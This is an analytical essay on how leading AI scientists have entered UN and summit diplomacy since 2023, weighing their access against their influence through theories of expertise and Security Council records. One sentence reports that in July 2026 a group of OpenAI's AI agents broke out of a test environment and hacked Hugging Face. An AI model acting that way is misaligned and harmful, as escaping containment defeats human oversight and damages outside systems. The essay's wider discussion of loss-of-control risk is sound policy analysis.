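# Leading AI Scientists in International Diplomacy: Roles, Selection and Influence

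## The scientists, the forums and the question

Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have brought a few eminent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers into international diplomacy. These scientists have briefed the UN Security Council, chaired a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, and joined UN expert bodies. Most had done technical work for decades before diplomats consulted them. Several became widely known to the public for defending the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control (the extinction-risk claim). Others in the group reject it. All of them had scientific standing, the authority that comes from discoveries, prizes, citations and posts. It is much easier to show that this standing earned them a hearing than that it changed anything governments say, build or do.

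### The scientists

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks from examples. Nearly all current AI systems use deep learning.

Bengio is the most involved in official work. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and his early work on neural networks for language fed into the methods behind today's chatbots. The World Economic Forum's profile *Yoshua Bengio* ranks him as the most cited living scientist in any field. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned in 2023. He also co-chairs the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) with the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize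 laureate, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. His third post is at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. Fortune (2026) listed the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute among its backers. The Future of Life Institute organised the first of the public warnings described below, so Bengio assesses evidence for governments while also pursuing a cause with funders who share it.

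Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, helped establish backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He works mainly through speeches and interviews.

LeCun developed convolutional networks, which transformed computer image recognition. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He announced his departure in late 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that within a month he was seeking money for a start-up at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* lists him as executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University. Among scientists of this rank, he is the best-known opponent of the claim that AI poses an extinction risk.

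Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig and has argued for years that machines pursuing fixed objectives are unsafe. Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs Google DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He is the only one of the nine who heads a leading developer of general-purpose AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also runs the start-up World Labs, led the team that built ImageNet, the large collection of labelled pictures on which deep learning first clearly beat older methods. Yejin Choi studies common sense and reasoning in language models. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists her as a professor of computer science at Stanford and a senior fellow of its institute for human-centred AI.

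Two of the nine work in China. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the 2000 Turing Award for contributions to the theory of computation, including the theory behind cryptography. He, Bengio and Russell have convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on AI ethics and on AI modelled on the brain, and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

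### The two warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model, eight days earlier. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed, and many thousands of others eventually did too.

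On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second warning, a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had not signed the March letter, signed this one, as did Bengio, Russell, Zeng, Hassabis and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign the March letter or the May statement.

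The two lists of names differ because the signatories were agreeing to different things. The March signatories asked for a specific act with a time limit, and a company that signed would have been promising to stop its own work. The May signatories ranked a risk but proposed no action, so scientists and company heads who disagreed about policy could both sign. A government could learn from the May text that eminent people thought the danger was serious, but not what they wanted done about it.

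### The forums

The Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and hold a veto, and its decisions can bind every UN member state. On AI, however, it has mainly held meetings, and their timing depends a good deal on which member holds the presidency. Under Rule 18 of the Council's procedure, which *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* reproduces, each member holds the presidency for one calendar month, in English alphabetical order. The president presides over meetings and represents the Council, according to the United Nations' *Leadership Positions in the Security Council*.

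A government can use its month-long presidency of the Council to promote a subject. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) recounts that Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. South Korea made AI the "signature event" of its presidency in September 2025. France held a ministerial briefing on the most advanced models in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University, identifies that briefing as the first Council meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. These meetings often involve no vote. Outside experts attend as briefers, who make a short statement, usually before the members speak, and take no part in negotiating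 or voting.

Council members also meet informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised a session on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea held one on AI and peace in April 2025. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists a further informal dialogue on 2 September 2026. The Council came closest to a general commitment in October 2024, when it undertook in a Swiss-drafted presidential statement to consider scientific advances more systematically. Its members disagree on how far to go. Some want the Council to keep up with the technology so that it can anticipate threats, while others, especially Russia, prefer to address the subject in the General Assembly and specialised negotiations.

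The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states. Under the UN Charter, it may discuss almost any matter and make recommendations. According to the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, it cannot pass legally binding resolutions or enforce what it recommends. But it approves the UN budget and can set up new bodies, and for AI these powers have mattered more than its recommendations. In a resolution of 26 August 2025, it set the terms of the UN Scientific Panel and of the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of states on AI governance that alternates between Geneva and New York.

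The UN Secretary-General can also gather experts on his own initiative, as António Guterres did in October 2023 with the High-Level Advisory Body, a temporary group of 39 people that finished its work in September 2024. The UN Scientific Panel is meant to last longer. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years and present an annual report to the Global Dialogue. They can assess evidence and publish it, but they cannot regulate anyone. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, but scientists must be free from political influence to be believed.

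Outside the UN, governments have held a series of AI summits: Bletchley in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The host sets the theme and sends the invitations. A summit usually produces a non-binding declaration that governments may sign. The Bletchley summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Such a report gives scientists months to work and control over a long text, which a briefing cannot. In return, they accept a narrow task. Bengio's team summarises research on the capabilities and risks of AI systems and how developers might reduce those risks, and leaves policy recommendations to others.

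### From warning to official role

The table covers the nine scientists from the public warnings to the end of 2026. It includes the Nobel Prizes because they allowed governments to introduce two of the nine as laureates, although a prize does not confer an official position.

| Date | Event | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Bengio and Russell sign the pause letter | Public signatories |
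| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | Private citizen |
| 30 May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Zeng and Hassabis sign the extinction statement | Public signatories |
| 18 July 2023 | Zeng briefs the Security Council under the British presidency | Briefer |
| October 2023 | Guterres names Zeng to the High-Level Advisory Body | Member |
| November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley back a scientific report under Bengio | Chair |
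| May 2024 | Bengio's team publishes an interim report before the Seoul summit | Chair |
| October 2024 | Hinton and Hassabis win Nobel Prizes | Laureates |
| 19 December 2024 | Li and LeCun brief the Security Council under the US presidency | Briefers |
| January 2025 | Bengio's team publishes the first full International AI Safety Report | Chair |
| 24 September 2025 | Bengio and Choi brief the Security Council under the South Korean presidency | Briefers |
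| February 2026 | Bengio joins the new UN Scientific Panel, which he goes on to co-chair | Member, then co-chair |
| 23 September 2026 | Bengio briefs the Security Council again, under the French presidency | Briefer and panel co-chair |
| 13 November 2026 | Hinton is on the programme of an EU leaders' summit in Dublin | Invited expert |

Zeng appeared before the Security Council seven weeks after signing the extinction statement. Li and LeCun also appeared there without having signed either warning, so signing one was clearly not a requirement. In September 2025 Ressa used the General Assembly's opening week to publicise a call for "AI Red Lines", international limits on unacceptable uses and behaviour of AI, which Bengio had also signed. Chow (2025), in *The UN’s AI warnings grow louder*, counted more than 200 politicians and scientists behind it. By the following year both Ressa and Bengio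 had gone from campaigning to running the UN's panel.

The scientists also now appear alongside AI company executives. At the September 2026 briefing, Bengio spoke with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) opened with the executives and mentioned Bengio later. In Dublin, where EU leaders held their first dedicated strategic discussion of AI, the organisers paired Hinton with Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) reports that Mensch would cover Europe's place in the industry, and Hinton would cover safety, cybersecurity, jobs and society.

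### Access and influence

Every official role in the table is a case of access, meaning that a government or an international body invited, heard or appointed a scientist. A scientist has influence when an agenda, a text, an institution or conduct changes in a way it would not have without them. Access can be counted from invitations, speaker lists and appointment notices, but influence is harder to establish because nobody can observe how the Council's debate of September 2025 would have gone without Bengio.

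Scientists can have access to governments without much influence over their policies, as the events of 24 September 2025 show. Bengio addressed the Security Council by video link that day. At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Bengio had rarely had better access, but on a conference stage in Montreal that same day he was discussing how governments had turned away from safety. A year later Kratsios returned to the Council and warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

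When a government agrees with a scientist, it is hard to tell whether the scientist influenced its position. A government that already wants international rules for AI has good reason to invite a speaker who will tell the Council that rules are urgent. The speech then looks as if it persuaded the government, even if officials settled the policy months before. France's case for the 2026 briefing was that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and is therefore the Council's business. France may have taken that case from scientists or chosen scientists to support it, and the meeting's programme is consistent with both.

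Events can also move scientists and governments together. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to a UN count reported by the Center on International Cooperation. The scientists' campaign took place during those years, but so did the release of ChatGPT, which let ministers try the technology themselves. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* began with such incidents that September, but the ministers listening had read about them too. The rise in mentions therefore doesn't show how much of the change was due to Bengio and how much to the news.

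Even a direct citation is weak evidence of influence. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Hinton while chairing the 2025 debate, although Hinton was not among the briefers, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Politicians quote famous people to support their positions as well as for guidance. The absence of a public record is also weak evidence that a scientist had no influence, because scientists may persuade officials in private. Stronger evidence would be a draft that changed after a scientist commented on it, an official's account of having changed position, or a government that adopted a scientist's proposal after first opposing it.

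## Theory: how a scientist could change what governments do

Political scientists disagree about what determines whether experts influence governments. John Kingdon stressed timing, while Peter Haas stressed agreement among experts. Roger Pielke focused on the role an expert chooses, and Christina Boswell on the government's own motives. Each account leads to a prediction that the records since 2023 could support or contradict.

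### Kingdon: timing

Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* sought to explain why people in government attend to some subjects and ignore others. He argued that problems, proposals and politics run in three separate streams. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. Elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who review research on this framework, describe a policy window as an often brief chance to join the three streams. The person who joins them, called a policy entrepreneur, invests time, reputation or money to get governments to take up a particular problem or proposal.

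The March 2023 pause letter had two of the three: a problem that GPT-4 had just made vivid and a precise proposal. But no government was ready to impose a moratorium. The May statement named a problem but made no proposal. By November, Britain was hosting a summit and wanted a result, and a scientific report was a modest enough proposal for other governments to accept.

If Kingdon is right, the same scientist making the same request should succeed while a window is open and fail once it has closed. Bengio is a good test case because his standing hardly fell between 2023 and 2025, while many governments lost interest in safety. If governments adopted one of his proposals with no summit, incident or change of government around the same time, that would count against the theory. The test becomes circular if a researcher infers from a success that a window was open. To avoid this, the researcher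 has to date the window from elections, incidents and summit calendars before looking at what happened to the proposal.

### Haas: agreement among experts

Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, started from the fact that governments often don't know what their interests are. A minister cannot bargain sensibly over the ozone layer without some idea of which chemicals destroy it and who would lose if they were banned. After a crisis, leaders may also be unsure who their allies are or whether their usual procedures still work. They then turn to specialists, who explain causes and likely consequences and may change what a government thinks it wants. If the specialists also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their ideas can outlast the crisis.

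Haas called a network of this kind an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise, and they share:

1. normative and principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces a problem and how policies would affect it;
3. notions of validity, meaning criteria for weighing and testing knowledge in their field;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning practices directed at a set of problems in the conviction that human welfare will benefit.

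Haas argued that members of such a community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, for example, he distinguished the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists.

He did not think that experts could override power, and how far states follow them depends on which states are strong. He also observed that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions. This implies that governments with different initial interests would move towards the same policy where experts agree, but would mostly keep to their existing politics where experts are divided.

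### AI scientists in 2023 against the four criteria

Haas treated economists as a profession but allowed that a subgroup, such as Keynesians, could be an epistemic community. Whether AI researchers form one therefore depends on which researchers are included. The natural group to consider first is the eminent researchers whom governments were consulting in 2023, whether or not they had signed the warnings.

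AI scientists meet the test of shared values, but only weakly, because the aims they have endorsed are so broad that almost anyone in the field could agree to them. Belfield (2020) records in *Activism by the AI Community* that more than 8,000 people signed a 2015 letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and that several thousand researchers endorsed principles drawn up at Asilomar, California, in 2017.

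Leading AI scientists fail the test of shared causal beliefs. Hinton and Bengio thought that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and LeCun did not. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) found a more basic disagreement among experts over whether AI was on course to transform society at all, for good or ill. They traced it to differing views on whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict, and what path technological progress follows over the long term. Better measurements of current systems would not settle any of these questions. Fisher and Severini note that Hinton attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

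AI researchers partly meet the third criterion. They largely agree on how to test an existing system, which is to run it on problems and publish the scores. But the extinction-risk claim was about systems nobody had built, and researchers had no accepted way to test it. For fields that rely on mathematical models, Haas suggested checking whether the experts' models contain the same key variables and equations. That check can't be applied to the May statement, which was a single sentence and contained no model.

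They also lack a common policy enterprise. Even the signatories alone lack one, because some wanted to halt training while others were still building larger models.

A smaller group who signed both warnings, including Bengio and Russell, comes closer to meeting all four criteria. But a group that small cannot claim to speak for the field, and politicians cited the authority of the field. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI, presenting them as an answer to scientists and experts who had "called on the world to act". Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the uniform view of experts when experts were deeply divided. They argue that policymakers defer to this community so readily because few outsiders understand the technology and no regulation will work without the cooperation of the people who build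 it.

The Secretary-General therefore responded to a group that plainly failed two of the four criteria. This is a problem for Haas's account if the criteria are conditions for getting any response, but less of one if they are conditions for lasting influence over policy. In that case, the group should run into trouble later, when governments that dislike a proposal quote eminent scientists who also oppose it.

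Only three years before the warnings, Belfield had reached nearly the opposite verdict. He found that AI researchers had strong shared causal beliefs and notions of validity, as well as common policy projects. His cases came from 2013 to 2019 and included the campaign against autonomous weapons and protests inside technology companies. He judged the researchers' prospects by five conditions taken from Mai'a Cross, whose review of the field, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on the concept had looked only at groups of scientists. Experts do better, on this list, when:

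- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- they have access to decision-makers;
- respected data exist and the experts' aims fit existing norms;
- they act at an early or technical stage;
- they are credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought that all five factors mostly favoured AI researchers, but he left open whether the researchers would stay united. In 2023, they publicly split over extinction risk.

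Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he was describing a movement close to his own work. He makes clear that some of the successes he lists also owed a good deal to employees' bargaining power. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, two months after 3,000 employees had signed a letter opposing it. Google needed those employees, who were hard to replace. Professors who brief diplomats lack this bargaining power because they have no labour to withhold.

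Haas's criteria may also be too strict. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the American experts who helped create the international idea of nuclear arms control. He found several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals. AI scientists were among each other's most prominent rivals on extinction, but they could perhaps form a similar alliance on a narrower question, such as whether developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release.

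### Pielke: the role a scientist chooses

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) argued that scientists choose whether and how to engage with politics, and that this choice affects science as well as policy. He derived four ideal roles from a two-by-two grid. One axis concerns the place of science in society. The other, according to a review in *American Scientist*, concerns whether experts in a democracy should join the contest between interests like everyone else or clarify the options for decision-makers.

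A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' questions when science can answer them. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the available options and may add new ones. In *SERIES*, a later online introduction to the framework, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website that lists the possible flights without recommending one. He does not object to open advocacy, but he criticizes the "stealth issue advocate", who campaigns while claiming only to report the science.

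The pause letter was open advocacy, since it asked for one course of action. The International AI Safety Report, which leaves recommendations to others, has the form of science arbitration. Bengio has done both under his own name, and his advocacy includes signing the 2025 call for red lines. Pielke recommends committees for arbitrating or brokering in a heated dispute, because he thinks any individual will find it very hard, given their biases and incomplete knowledge.

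Pielke wrote mainly about how experts ought to behave, so these predictions about results are inferences from his framework. If it is right, governments that oppose regulation will be more willing to accept a committee's assessment than an advocate's demand, even if the same scientist is behind both. If advocacy by the committee's chair damages the assessment, its critics will cite the chair's campaigning as well as the assessment's contents. If governments that oppose regulation treat the assessment and the campaigning exactly alike, the choice of role matters less than Pielke supposed.

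### Boswell: the government's motives

Unlike the first three accounts, which begin with the experts, Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* begins with the governments that consult them. Studying European immigration policy, Boswell found two uses of research that were just as likely as the one usually assumed, improving policy. Officials may want experts to lend authority to a preference they already hold, which she calls the substantiating function. Or they may want to gain legitimacy by showing that they are capable of sound decisions. Neither use requires the content of the advice to change anything.

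Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Boswell (2020) wrote in *The Return of the Expert* that a government also seemed to be using scientific advice as an "insurance policy", so that it could blame the advice if things went wrong.

Haas had conceded much of this. He wrote that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they want for political reasons, and that they can later point to the experts to spread the blame. But he added that experts brought in for political reasons may still move a policy towards goals the leaders had not intended.

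If Boswell's account is right, we would expect a government to settle its position before it chooses its experts, and to choose people who agree with it. We would also expect officials to mention a scientist's prizes and posts more often than the findings, and governments with opposed policies to present equally eminent scientists with opposed views. If officials regularly invited scientists who disagreed with them and then revised a policy, that would be evidence against Boswell's account and for Haas's.

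### Five results and the evidence for each

Much of the argument over whether a scientist "influenced" AI policy arises because people use the word for very different outcomes. The table separates five outcomes, of which the first is access and the other four are possible forms of influence.

| Result | What happens | Evidence that the scientist made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | A government or international body hears or appoints the scientist | A speaker list or appointment notice is enough to establish access |
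| Agenda | Officials take up a subject they had not planned to discuss | Plans that lacked the subject before the scientist raised it, and records of why officials added it |
| Wording | An official text includes the scientist's claim, term or proposed commitment | Dated drafts from before and after the scientist's comments, and a check that nobody else had supplied the same words |
| Institution | Governments create or redesign a body | An earlier proposal by the scientist that matches the body in specific features, and the rival designs that governments turned down |
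| Conduct | A government or company spends, builds, bans or stops something | A departure from earlier plans, reasons that officials recorded at the time, and a comparison with similar governments or companies that the scientist did not reach |

By 2020, the campaign against autonomous weapons had put the subject on the diplomatic agenda, and arguably led to an institution, without much change in what governments did. According to Belfield, campaigners launched it in early 2013, and late that year the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to consider the subject. The talks later moved from a meeting of experts to a formal group of governmental experts. But in 2020 there was still no ban, and military research continued.

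The researchers' best-known open letter, which 4,500 AI and robotics specialists eventually signed, came out in July 2015, so it cannot have put the subject on an agenda that governments had agreed in 2013. Any credit for that belongs to earlier work by researchers and campaigners. Influence also does not have to go through the rows of the table in order. The Google employees changed their company's conduct without any treaty or UN body.

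### Influence or agreement?

The main objection is that a scientist's influence on a government cannot be distinguished from the government already agreeing with the scientist. Haas can explain France's 2026 briefing, for example, as persuasion, and Boswell can explain it as a government finding an expert who supports its existing view. More cases of the same kind would not help, because both accounts predict them. Even prior agreement does not rule out influence, since a minister who agreed with Bengio before meeting him may have taken the view from officials who had read his work years earlier. And if Bengio had stayed silent, Russell or someone else might have made the same case to the same effect.

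The best reply is process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for evidence of the intermediate steps it predicts, such as drafts, meetings and dates. Persuasion and agreement may lead to the same policy, but they should leave different records. Haas called the work "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the experts and their beliefs, follows their dealings with decision-makers, works out which credible alternatives their influence ruled out, and then tries to explain the decision without reference to that influence.

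Suppose a summit declaration includes a sentence on loss of human control, and a scientist claims credit for it. If the scientist persuaded the hosts, the sentence should be missing from the early drafts and appear after the scientist commented. The evidence is stronger if the sentence uses unusual words that the scientist had used before. If the hosts had already decided to include the sentence, it should be in a draft written before they invited the scientist.

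Some clues are worth far more than others, and a little arithmetic shows why. A piece of evidence should change the odds in favour of influence by this ratio:

*chance of finding the evidence if the scientist made the difference ÷ chance of finding it if the government had already decided*

An invitation to speak is about as likely whether or not the scientist made the difference, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Suppose instead that the scientist's distinctive phrase would appear in a later draft 30 per cent of the time if the scientist had made the difference, and 3 per cent of the time otherwise. The ratio is then 10, and even odds become ten to one. These percentages are invented, and in practice nobody knows them exactly, but they illustrate why one dated draft can be stronger evidence than a long list of speaking engagements.

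The method can be applied to Guterres's response to the extinction statement. He said publicly that he was answering the experts' warning, which is better evidence of their influence than timing alone. But on Boswell's account, a leader who already had a plan would say the same thing. A version of his proposals written before 30 May 2023 would help considerably in deciding whether the warning shaped them or he had already planned them, especially if it already contained the main elements.

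Process tracing has practical limits in diplomacy because governments seldom publish negotiating drafts and scientists have an incentive to remember themselves as persuasive. Haas therefore also wanted to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the periods before and after their involvement. Comparing countries is unusually hard for AI because the 2023 warnings reached every government through the news at about the same time. Researchers can still compare governments that later worked closely with a scientist with those that did not, though the first group may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

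## Meeting records: what scientists told the Security Council

The Security Council publishes a word-for-word record of its formal meetings, so readers can compare what a scientist asked for with what governments said later in the same meeting. Six outside experts spoke at the first three formal meetings on AI: Jack Clark and Yi Zeng in July 2023, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li in December 2024, and Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi in September 2025. Clark spoke as a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, while the other five held research posts.

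### How a briefing works

Rule 39 of the Council's procedure allows it to invite outsiders to supply it with information. In July 2023, according to the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the Secretary-General spoke first, then Clark and Zeng, then all fifteen members. The meeting took two hours and ten minutes, or about seven minutes a speaker. According to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), the December 2024 meeting kept the same order and ran five minutes longer. Across the two meetings, each of the four experts spoke once, and no member asked them a question.

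Governments mostly write their speeches before the briefers speak. The presidency circulates a concept note beforehand, a short paper that explains the theme and guides the discussion. Britain's covering letter for its note is dated four days before the 2023 meeting (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, 2023). South Korea's letter for the 2025 debate is dated 18 September, six days ahead, according to the United Nations transcript.

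The speeches show signs of this preparation. Mozambique and Russia discussed Britain's concept note. Brazil's representative opened with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written, and Russia's described asking a chatbot a question while preparing for the meeting.

A speech that merely agrees with a scientist is therefore weak evidence that the scientist persuaded anyone. A direct quotation is stronger evidence because it is unlikely to have been in a speech drafted before the meeting, although the scientist may have shared their remarks in advance.

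### What the first four briefers asked for

| Briefer | Employer | Main claim about risk | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, July 2023 | Anthropic | People can misuse AI systems, and nobody fully understands how they behave | Ways for governments to test systems for dangerous abilities and flaws |
| Yi Zeng, July 2023 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction | A Security Council working group on AI for peace and security |
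| Yann LeCun, December 2024 | Meta and New York University | No evidence that current AI poses an existential risk | A free, open AI model trained across the world, and common rules that do not hinder open models |
| Fei-Fei Li, December 2024 | Stanford University | AI can be misused, and a few companies and countries control much of its development | Public investment and a multilateral AI research institute |

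Clark argued that companies had the computers, data and money to build the most powerful AI systems, and knew more about those systems than any government did. He compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. He said governments could not write rules that held developers to account because there were no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems, and he wanted measurement to come before any grand policy. Clark, an executive himself, was asking governments to test the systems of companies like his own, but he did not ask them to limit what those companies could build.

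Zeng told the Council that the AI systems of 2023 were information-processing tools with no real understanding, and so were "not truly intelligent", but that they still carried a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he argued, humans had no protection against an AI that exploited their weaknesses, and such a system would be dangerous because it did not understand what it was doing, or even know what death meant. In the long term, he said, nobody had given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect people, and finding one might take decades.

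He concluded from this that AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries, and that humans should keep the final say over nuclear weapons. His proposal for a working group was the only one from the four that the Council could have carried out by itself. He thought experts would find it easier to agree on scientific points and could then help members with their decisions.

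LeCun spoke mostly about benefits. He expected everyone to have a staff of AI assistants within a decade, and he worried that a handful of companies would then control what people read and learn. To prevent this, he wanted foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular uses, to be free and open, so that anyone could download them and adapt them to any language or culture. He also proposed that governments collect cultural material, place supercomputers in several regions and train one universal model together.

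LeCun told the Council that people had downloaded the Llama models of his employer, Meta, 650 million times since mid-2023 and had published 85,000 models derived from them. He also asked governments to unify their rules so that nothing hindered the development and release of open models. Whatever its other merits, this request would have helped Meta, but nobody in the chamber remarked on the company's direct interest.

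Li agreed with LeCun that too few organisations controlled AI, but her remedy was public funding. She urged governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it, and cited a US pilot programme that offers researchers computing power and government data. Several countries would fund her proposed institute, a network of research centres that would also set norms for responsible development. She listed biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as risks, but said that much remained unknown about the scale of each.

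### LeCun and Bengio

Nine months after LeCun's briefing, the Council heard from Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him. Bengio had signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the call for AI red lines. Diplomats could not decide which of the two scientists to believe by comparing their prizes.

LeCun told the Security Council there was no evidence that "current forms of AI" posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He argued that the systems of 2024 did not understand the physical world, lacked lasting memory and could not really reason or plan. His denial was limited to current systems, but the extinction-risk claim is about advanced AI, and the limits of 2024 systems are weak evidence of what later systems will be able to do.

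He also conceded to the Council that there was "no question" that AI would at some point match and surpass human intellectual abilities, which many sceptics dispute. He thought superintelligent systems might arrive over the next decade or two and would still do what people told them. He and Bengio therefore disagree mainly about whether people will be able to direct a system more capable than they are.

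LeCun told the Council that guardrails would shape the behaviour of these systems much as unbreakable laws would shape human behaviour, but he did not explain how an engineer would build such a guardrail or check that it worked. Zeng had told the Council seventeen months earlier that nobody had solved the problem. Neither man offered evidence that would let a minister judge, though seven minutes is hardly enough time to present any.

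The two scientists disagreed about policy as well as predictions, and governments could not fully satisfy both. LeCun wanted governments to remove obstacles to releasing open models. A red line that ruled out some dangerous ability would be such an obstacle, because a developer cannot take back a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

The Council had little opportunity to examine this disagreement because it heard the two men at separate meetings, under different presidencies and with different concept notes. LeCun's fellow briefer in 2024 did not address his claim about existential risk, and the members who spoke after him neither repeated it nor rebutted him by name.

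South Korea's representative did contradict him in substance, warning in December 2024 that future threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. The representative had just cited Henry Kissinger's last book, on AI and the international order, but did not attribute any of the warning to a scientist. So South Korea held this view nine months before it gave Bengio a platform, as Boswell's account of governments and their experts would predict.

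The September 2025 meeting was also much larger. It was an open debate, in which UN members outside the Council may speak, and it continued in two resumed sessions. According to the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*, its purpose was for states to exchange views on AI's evolving role in peace and security. Choi came from the same Stanford institute for human-centred AI that Li was co-directing when she spoke in 2024, within a year of Choi's briefing.

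The UN press office's account of that day, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, opens with speakers warning of an "existential threat to humanity". The phrase resembles the language of the 2023 extinction statement, but the speakers applied it to the misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by armed forces. The Council has dealt with weapons in the wrong hands since 1946 and is less familiar with the problem of a system that escapes everyone's control. Governments may use the scientists' strongest language while worrying about misuse rather than loss of control.

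### What governments repeated

In July 2023, no government took up Zeng's proposal for a working group. China, his own country, came closest when its ambassador suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts. A study is much less than a standing group of experts, and the ambassador did not attribute the idea to Zeng.

Statements by China and the United States were in line with Clark's request for testing, but both governments were describing work they had begun before he spoke. China called for stronger evaluation of AI systems throughout their use, and the United States described a voluntary framework for managing their risks. Clark had named the American framework, along with new Chinese rules, as encouraging examples of what he wanted.

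Switzerland gave the clearest sign that any delegation was listening to Zeng and Clark. Its representative quoted Zeng's line that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human", and said Clark had made clear why governments, businesses and researchers need a common framework. The rest of the speech was about human-centred AI and existing international law, so Switzerland probably used the quotation to support a position it already held.

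Speakers other than the briefers brought up that spring's extinction warnings. Guterres, who spoke before the briefers, said that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Ecuador raised the "alignment" problem, which is how to make sure AI systems pursue what people want, and compared the researchers working on it to Einstein and Oppenheimer. Albania called those who warned of a danger to civilisation "more alarmist", but said that the technology's speed and obscurity rightly raised serious questions.

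Mozambique made the most specific commitment. Its deputy foreign minister said that if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states would need to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. This left the burden of proof with the scientists, but it went further in principle than most other governments, which only listed opportunities and risks.

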